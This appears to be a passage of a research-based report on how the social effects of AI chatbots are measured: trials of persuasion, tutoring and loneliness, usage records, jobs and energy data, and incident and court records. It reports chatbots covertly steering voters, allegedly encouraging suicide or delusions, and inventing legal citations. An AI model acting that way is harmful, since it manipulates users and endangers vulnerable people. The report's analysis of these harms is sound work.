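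Users in the covert persuasion group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This chatbot was given only special instructions, not extra training. A company could train a more persuasive model, but stronger persuasion would also be easier to detect. The trial is good evidence that covert persuasion has little effect. It is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot how to vote, because they are inviting its advice.

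### Three tutors with different results

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 found a sizeable gain, a small gain and a loss. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) found the largest gain, in a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly picked half of the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms carried on as usual. Teachers set the goals, wrote opening questions, had students work in pairs with Gemini and then led a discussion. Use averaged about 15 hours, more than the 12 requested.

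Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations in eight weeks, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The report equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent is so large because the conversion implies that students in those countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most.

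Google was testing its own product, although an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and ran the tests. The AI classrooms also got shared tablets or computers and a new lesson structure. Either might have helped without a chatbot, so the design can't isolate Gemini's effect.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied an AI tutor that students had to seek out. The students attended 18 Tennessee middle schools, where they were behind and had daily remedial sessions. Over two school years, the researchers randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Other grades continued with teachers and software that had no AI tutor. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as earlier research suggests Khan Academy would without AI.

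Students made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The programme costs about $15 per student a year and may still be good value, but most of the benefit probably came from the practice.

The University of Maryland's provost wanted evidence before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add it to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Where instructors with and without the assistant taught sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90.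 Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If using the assistant caused the whole loss, an average fall of 0.29 standard deviations would mean that each user lost 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. It is hard to believe that a few questions to a chatbot would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%.

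Access might have lowered grades in some other way, for instance by suggesting to students that AI was welcome and so leading them to ChatGPT. Or the instructors in the two groups may have differed by chance, a serious possibility with only 30 of them. The assistant also gave students the answer by default, and only two instructors ended the term with it in the mode that guides students towards an answer. The Maryland result is a reason to run a larger trial, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the damage done by AI tutoring.

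That setting could matter a lot. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. Students given a version limited to tutoring-style guidance did not do worse on the exam.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers put students directly into tutoring sessions for the GRE, an American graduate entrance exam, and AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. A model can evidently teach a student who is working with it, but getting students to do so is harder. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an old "five-percent problem"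 in educational software, in which only about one student in 20 uses a product as directed.

### Loneliness and dependence

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI jointly ran the best-known trial of emotional effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

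People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

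The study randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot. For a given amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, although heavy use erased the advantage. This comparison isn't purely random, because it adjusts for time spent chatting, and the engaging voice led people to chat longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). The adjustment therefore removes part of the voice's effect.

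A larger trial varied the model's behaviour more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths of this behaviour and had them talk to the model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once. Unlike the MIT trial, this design can separate the effect of relationship-seeking behaviour from the effect of repeated use.

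Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied what happens when people who already rely on AI lose it, which neither previous trial shows. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked more than 30 AI assistants on participants' browsers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person.

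Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, but some of those who gave it up said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to the AI. A tool can therefore reduce contact between people even when nobody treats it as a companion. The effect on loneliness was small, though, equivalent to moving from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile, and the researchers found no significant change in mood or broader well-being. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have excluded people who were deeply attached to a chatbot.

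### From a trial to a country

A trial gives the average effect on its participants. Estimating the effect on a whole country requires assumptions about how many people would have the same experience, how long the effect would last, what would counteract it, and whether real users resemble the volunteers. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people have to receive a message as well as accept it.

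Consider a referendum on a basic income in which a company secretly decides that its popular chatbot will argue for "yes" whenever a user asks about the vote. The open conversation in Velez's trial suggests a shift of 21 percentage points. Applying that to the whole electorate would be wrong for four reasons, each of which needs its own number:

- **Exposure, 6%.** Assume that 40% of voters use the chatbot and 15% of those discuss the referendum with it at length. In late September 2026, Anthropic classified 0.51% of American conversations with Claude as being about elections or voting. At 100 conversations per user over a campaign, that makes one for every two users, but a few politically keen people probably have most of them.
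- **Persistence, 40%.** In a separate test of attitudes to social media, Velez and colleagues found that about 60% of an effect remained after three weeks. About 15% remained after five to ten months in the comparison with expert humans. If most conversations take place a month or two before the vote, 40% is a reasonable guess.
- **Counter-argument, half cancelled.** The "no" campaign will respond, and users may consult a rival chatbot.
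- **Who chooses to ask, two thirds as movable.** People who raise politics tend to follow it, and their minds are usually harder to change than those of paid participants.

The estimated shift is then

21 × 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.17 percentage points

With 100 million voters, this is about 170,000 votes, enough to decide only an extremely close referendum. Other defensible assumptions give very different answers:

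| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have the conversation | 1% | 6% | 30% |
| Share of the effect left on voting day | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| Share that opponents don't cancel | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Movability compared with trial participants | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Shift in the vote, in percentage points | 0.008 | 0.17 | 5.0 |

The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one, while varying the trial's result across its confidence interval, from 17 to 25 points, changes the estimate by only about a fifth in either direction. Another survey experiment on persuasion would therefore do little to narrow the range. Developers have records of how many people discuss an election with a chatbot and for how long, and a count from those records would help much more.

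The covert part of Velez's trial provides a rough check on the table because its result already reflects missed exposure and some fading of the effect. If 40% of voters used a chatbot like that one and it moved them by 1 percentage point, the national shift would be 0.4 points. This is within the table's range, but the chatbot's true effect might be zero.

Results for AI tutors need similar adjustments. A ministry that gave every school an AI tutor and left students to decide whether to use it should expect results closer to Tennessee's than to Sierra Leone's. Thousands of ordinary teachers also might not prepare their lessons as carefully as a few dozen who had a day's training and knew that researchers were watching.

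### Rare harms, slow changes and institutions

Even the larger trials are too small to find rare harms. If none of 2,028 participants suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/2,028, or one in 680. At that rate, nearly 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be harmed. Researchers would need about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000, and far more to show that the chatbot caused it. They also have to protect participants, so they may exclude or withdraw the people most at risk, such as someone in a suicidal crisis.

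Slow changes are hard to study because participants drop out and the models change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but users chose how much to use the service, and only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey. Randomly assigning people to a companion for five years would prevent this self-selection but increase dropout. The product would also change during a long trial, so the results would describe a model no longer in use. Products changed even in shorter studies. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the eight-week study in Sierra Leone, and Khanmigo began opening by default halfway through the second year of the Tennessee study.

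A trial can miss effects on institutions because they reach the control group too. If universities replace essays with oral exams because of chatbots, students who never use chatbots must take the oral exams too, so comparing users with non-users will not reveal the change. In Maryland, students without the course assistant could still use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding one more chatbot to those already available. Zhao's participants gave up AI while most of their friends presumably kept using it. If everyone gave it up, people might have more reason to help one another, or they might be too busy doing work that AI used to do.

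Researchers can randomise whole classrooms and schools, and a government could introduce a tool in some districts before others. Nobody can do the same with a country's court system, press or party system, because the country has only one of each and there is no control group.

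## Records of use, jobs and energy

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can study records of ordinary activity. Developers store conversations, payroll companies store wages, and data centres meter their electricity. These records cover far more people than any trial, often for years. But people weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots or to hold jobs that chatbots could do, so most patterns in the records have more than one possible cause.

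### How developers study conversations without reading them

People send ChatGPT billions of messages a day, far too many for anyone to read, and some of them are about illnesses, affairs or debts. Anthropic's answer to both problems is a system called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (2024), the company's paper on the system, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describe these steps:

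1. The system draws a random sample of conversations, for example 250,000 from a few weeks.
2. An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user was working on, leaving out anything private.
3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
4. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few users.
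5. A model gives each remaining group a title and a short description.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio got the category right 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which change topic more often than artificial ones.

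The results also depend on how the researcher words the question. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking for each user's attitude to running. The model has to give an answer for everyone, so it might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers to sit still and therefore dislikes running. Similarly, if the researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will report a fault in every one.

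The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare events. If a chatbot talked a dozen people in the sample into stopping their medication, step 4 would probably remove their group for being too small. Anthropic's safety staff run the system without the minimums and can trace results to individual accounts, so the company can find rare harms that its published summaries cannot include.

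Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from summaries Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the system's protections are not enough.

### What people do with ChatGPT and Claude

The best-known study of ChatGPT's users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and a Harvard colleague. They had models sort messages by topic. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression were fairly rare. Writing was the main use at work.

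Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% of the total in a year, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, United Nations University's summary of the study. The number of work messages did not fall, because total use grew several-fold over the same period. About one message in ten involved tutoring, or about 250 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone, but most of these tutoring messages were presumably sent without a teacher.

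OpenAI has since updated these figures in *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers the second quarter of the year. It distinguishes "asking", or seeking information, from "doing", or having ChatGPT produce something. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work. Making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages.

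These figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. They exclude business and education products and the programming agent Codex, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *2026Q1 update* (2026), so they understate use at work and school. They could also mislead about trends. If a bank bought company accounts for staff who had been using their own, the figures would show work use falling even if it had not.

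Claude's users differ from OpenAI's, so the two companies' records show different patterns of AI use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the newest in that series, about a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work, even without counting Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m.

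Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary conversations. People writing a blog post with Claude typically went back and forth 13 times in a chat, but wrote only one instruction in Claude Code. People who delegate this much have fewer chances to correct a mistake along the way, though they may still check the finished post.

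The records show which tasks people use AI for, but not what jobs they hold. Anthropic assigns each conversation to the occupation that usually does that kind of work, so a restaurant owner who asks about a tax form may count as an accountant. To learn more about its users, the company surveyed them and linked the answers of about 9,700 to samples of their conversations. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and over a third put a junior colleague's risk above 60%. People who delegated the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects, perhaps because enthusiasts delegate more. The sample is far from typical. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

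### From a rate to a number of people

Usage records can also turn a rare problem into a count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The estimate therefore amounts to

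0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

At the 1.2 billion weekly users of December 2026, the same rate would mean 1.8 million people, though the rate may have changed.

An estimate like this relies on software that detects the signs. As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, false alarms add up when true cases are rare. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so suppose that the detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.15% is the true rate, a million users include 1,500 true cases, of whom the detector flags 1,350. It also flags about 999 of the other 998,500. The share of flagged users who are true cases is

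1,350/(1,350 + 999) ≈ 57%

The detector correctly clears 99.9% of the people who show no such signs, but more than four in ten of the users it flags would be flagged wrongly. That share rises as the problem becomes rarer. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the same detector would be wrong about 61% of the people it flagged.

Errors also distort the estimate itself. If f is the share of users the detector flags, s the share of true cases it catches and e its false-alarm rate, the true rate is

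p = (f − e)/(s − e)

If OpenAI's 0.15% was simply the share of users its software flagged, the error rates above would put the true rate at 0.056%, or about 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the true rate would be 0.156%, or slightly more than 1.2 million people. OpenAI therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. It warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

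Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT made these people safer or less safe. Some would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have called a crisis line because ChatGPT told them to.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are better evidence of effects on employment than conversations are. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

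Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have reached 1.10 times their original level instead of 0.89. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Nearly half of this gap is growth that did not occur in exposed jobs, rather than jobs that were lost. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

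The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided occupations by how people use Claude for them. Young workers' employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over to Claude, but not where they mostly worked alongside it. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is responsible, since most other causes would not follow that division.

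Several other causes are still possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made firms more cautious about hiring. Remote work may have made beginners harder to train, or their work easier to send abroad. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for each one. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

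| Adjustment | Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that rates were a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

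Education is the main alternative explanation for the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. This result is hard to interpret because most exposed jobs require a degree. The adjustment rightly removes any harm to graduates from causes other than AI, but if AI has hurt graduates, it also removes part of the effect that the researchers were trying to measure. A similar gap appears among jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against a general slump in graduate hiring as the explanation.

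The data have other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, though they had roughly returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

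### Studies that found little effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average. But the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

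Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and more than 80% reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. Total employment at the American firms in the ADP payroll data rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

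These findings conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly studied the pay and hours of people who had jobs in 2023 and 2024. If AI leads an accounting firm to take on two trainees instead of four, the existing staff keep their hours and pay, and the two trainees it didn't hire don't appear in its records. Denmark's labour laws and economy also differ from America's, and the American gap was smaller in 2024 than it is now.

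The young workers in question are also a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point gap for these workers would lower total employment by at most

0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10 ≈ 1.2%

Normal swings in the economy can easily hide a change of that size over three and a half years, but it would still matter a great deal to a 23-year-old looking for a first job in customer service. The absence of mass unemployment is therefore good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weak evidence that beginners are fine.

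### More code and slightly more software

If AI is changing employment, it should also change how much people produce. Programmers are the obvious group to study because they adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

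Doubling the number of pull requests while the share reversed stays constant is impressive, but the firm had told its developers to produce more, and a developer can double the number by splitting the same work into smaller ones. The constant share also means there are twice as many reversals to deal with.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along, at what reaches users. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose that it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A release then takes

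0.36/2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of the original time. The team can publish 1/0.77, or about 1.3 times, as many releases, which is the increase that the researchers found. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit, but any realistic figure would give a gain far below 180%.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

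Anthropic also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, consistent with the ADP data. Managers increasingly looked for judgment and the ability to work independently, which usually come with experience. Still, one company's records aren't conclusive. Anthropic is growing fast, sells the product in question, and has staff who know it better than almost anyone else.

### Energy and water

The best published measurement of energy use comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a microwave oven uses in one second. The table compares this with the 2025 figures from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Mistral.

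| Source | What it covers | Energy | Water | Carbon dioxide equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, narrow count | Median text prompt, active AI chips only | 0.10 Wh | 0.12 mL | 0.02 g |
| Google, full count | The same prompt, with other processors, idle machines and cooling | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | 0.03 g |
| Altman | An "average query", not defined | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL | Not given |
| Mistral | A reply of about 400 tokens, with a life-cycle method | Not given | 45 mL | 1.14 g |

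The two rows for Google describe the same prompt, but the figure in one is more than twice the figure in the other. A company that counted only its active chips could look twice as efficient as Google without using any less electricity.

Mistral's figure for water is about 170 times Google's, while its figure for emissions is about 40 times as high. If the only difference were that Mistral's model used more electricity, the two ratios should be similar. Much of the difference must come from how and where the companies measured. Google counted the water that cools its data centres, but not the water that power stations use. If generating a kilowatt-hour takes three litres, Google's 0.24 watt-hours add another 0.72 millilitres, which nearly quadruples its total. Mistral's life-cycle method also includes the manufacture of the servers.

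Reported emissions also depend on the accounting method. Google counts the clean electricity it buys, even if a data centre's local grid is burning gas at the time. If emissions were instead calculated from a local grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.1 grams, three times the published figure. Both methods are standard in corporate accounting, but the local one is more useful to people who live near the power station.

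A median is also a poor guide to the total. Suppose that nine people each send a short prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours, and a tenth person asks an agent to write a program, which uses 24 watt-hours. The median is still 0.24, but the average is about 2.6, eleven times as high. Token counts suggest that such differences are common. According to Anthropic, work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. The ratio between the two is at least 15 to 1, without counting the longest tasks in Claude Code.

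If Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per message was a true average in mid-2025, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages took about 850 megawatt-hours. At that rate, ChatGPT used as much electricity every day and a half as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The average has probably changed since then, but it is hard to guess whether it has risen or fallen. Google reported that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but people now give models much longer tasks. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023 despite becoming more efficient. For a town deciding whether to allow a data centre, the site's total demand for power and water matters far more than the amount used per prompt.

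### Records that only developers hold

Outsiders can study some of these effects without a developer's help. Payroll companies and tax offices have employment records, anyone can count software releases, and a utility knows how much power a data centre uses. But only the company running the model can work out how much of that power went to a particular product, or to training rather than answering users. Similarly, only the developer has the counts of election conversations that were missing from the referendum example.

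Developers publish parts of these records. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides tables that anyone can download, but OpenAI chose the categories. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, said of such data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it" (Guo, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*). Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which analyses conversations from other sources. Volunteers can also donate their histories, as they did for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, but people with something to hide are less likely to volunteer.

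Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved tasks with real consequences, such as legal or financial questions, though people usually set the direction and adapted what Claude wrote. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block a finding for being unflattering.

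The researchers never saw the conversations, however, so they could not easily tell when the system had put some in the wrong group. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on Claude's data. Anthropic's staff also removed or edited results covering less than 5% of the conversations in each study, mostly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards.

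Answering some questions requires records from more than one organisation. To find out whether heavy users of ChatGPT go on to earn more or less, researchers would have to link OpenAI's usage records to tax records, with the users' consent. Humlum and Vestergaard came close, but they had no access to the conversations, so they had to ask people how they used chatbots.

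## Reports of misuse and of individual harms

Usage records cover millions of conversations but seldom show whether anyone was harmed. A case report starts with a harm, and someone then tries to establish what the chatbot contributed to it. For example, a judge looks up a cited precedent and finds that it doesn't exist, or parents read their son's chats after his death. One well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often that harm happens, because nobody reports the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

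### How an incident database counts

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Journalists, academics and others supply the material, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for a case to qualify. Stanford HAI's AI Index, which relies on the database, counts 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

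The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the editors accepted for the whole of 2025. The editors' records are more reliable, but they take longer to compile and lean towards English-language media and well-publicised events. Both databases cover every kind of AI, not only language models.

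Incidents also differ too much in size for a count of them to measure harm. In one of Stanford HAI's examples, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that he was in a relationship with them, and some sent money. In another, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update loosened its filters.

A rising count has three possible causes, which multiply together:

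recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled and the editors recorded the same share of harms, harms per use fell by 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78). If use doubled but the editors couldn't keep up and recorded only half as large a share, harms per use rose by 55%. The database doesn't show which of these happened, and even its totals for past years change because the editors keep adding old cases.

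Wider use is the safest explanation for the rise in reports, since the number of messages sent to ChatGPT grew several-fold in a year. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* also links the rise to wider deployment. A business survey in the AI Index is a partial check because it doesn't depend on the press. In both years, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Total harm has therefore probably grown, though each use may well have become safer.

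### Invented citations in court

The best-documented cases of harm from language models come from court records. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined a plaintiff's lawyers $5,000 for citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, now keeps a list of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

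The list grew 17-fold in about a year and a half. It had 129 cases in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. On October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a count that the vendor Vaquill (2026) took from Charlotin's page.

The growth came even though models became less likely to invent facts over the same period. More lawyers were using them, and judges and opponents had learned to check. Specialised software still has the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering.

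Judges have become less patient with lawyers who file AI-generated errors. One wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," in a ruling described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers caught this way sometimes win because they were right on the merits. In January, Judge Linda Kevins of New York described a more common harm, the time and money that the court and the other side waste checking these filings.

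Charlotin's list includes only cases in which somebody noticed the mistake. The worst outcome would be a judge deciding a case wrongly because of an invented precedent, and the list would not include that case if nobody discovered the mistake. The 2,184 cases also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and isolated him from people close to him. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In an earlier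 case against Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the Constitution protected its chatbot's output as free speech.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Both sides could be right about what the chats contain, since a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to seek help and still write something dangerous in another reply.

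In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with 11 other cases. Only some of the 12 are wrongful death suits, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes them all that way. The motion to group them discussed eight cases, only five of which involved a death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions or damaged their mental health.

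More suits have followed. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen cases could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' cases therefore depend partly on what OpenAI promised, which is easier to prove than what caused a death.

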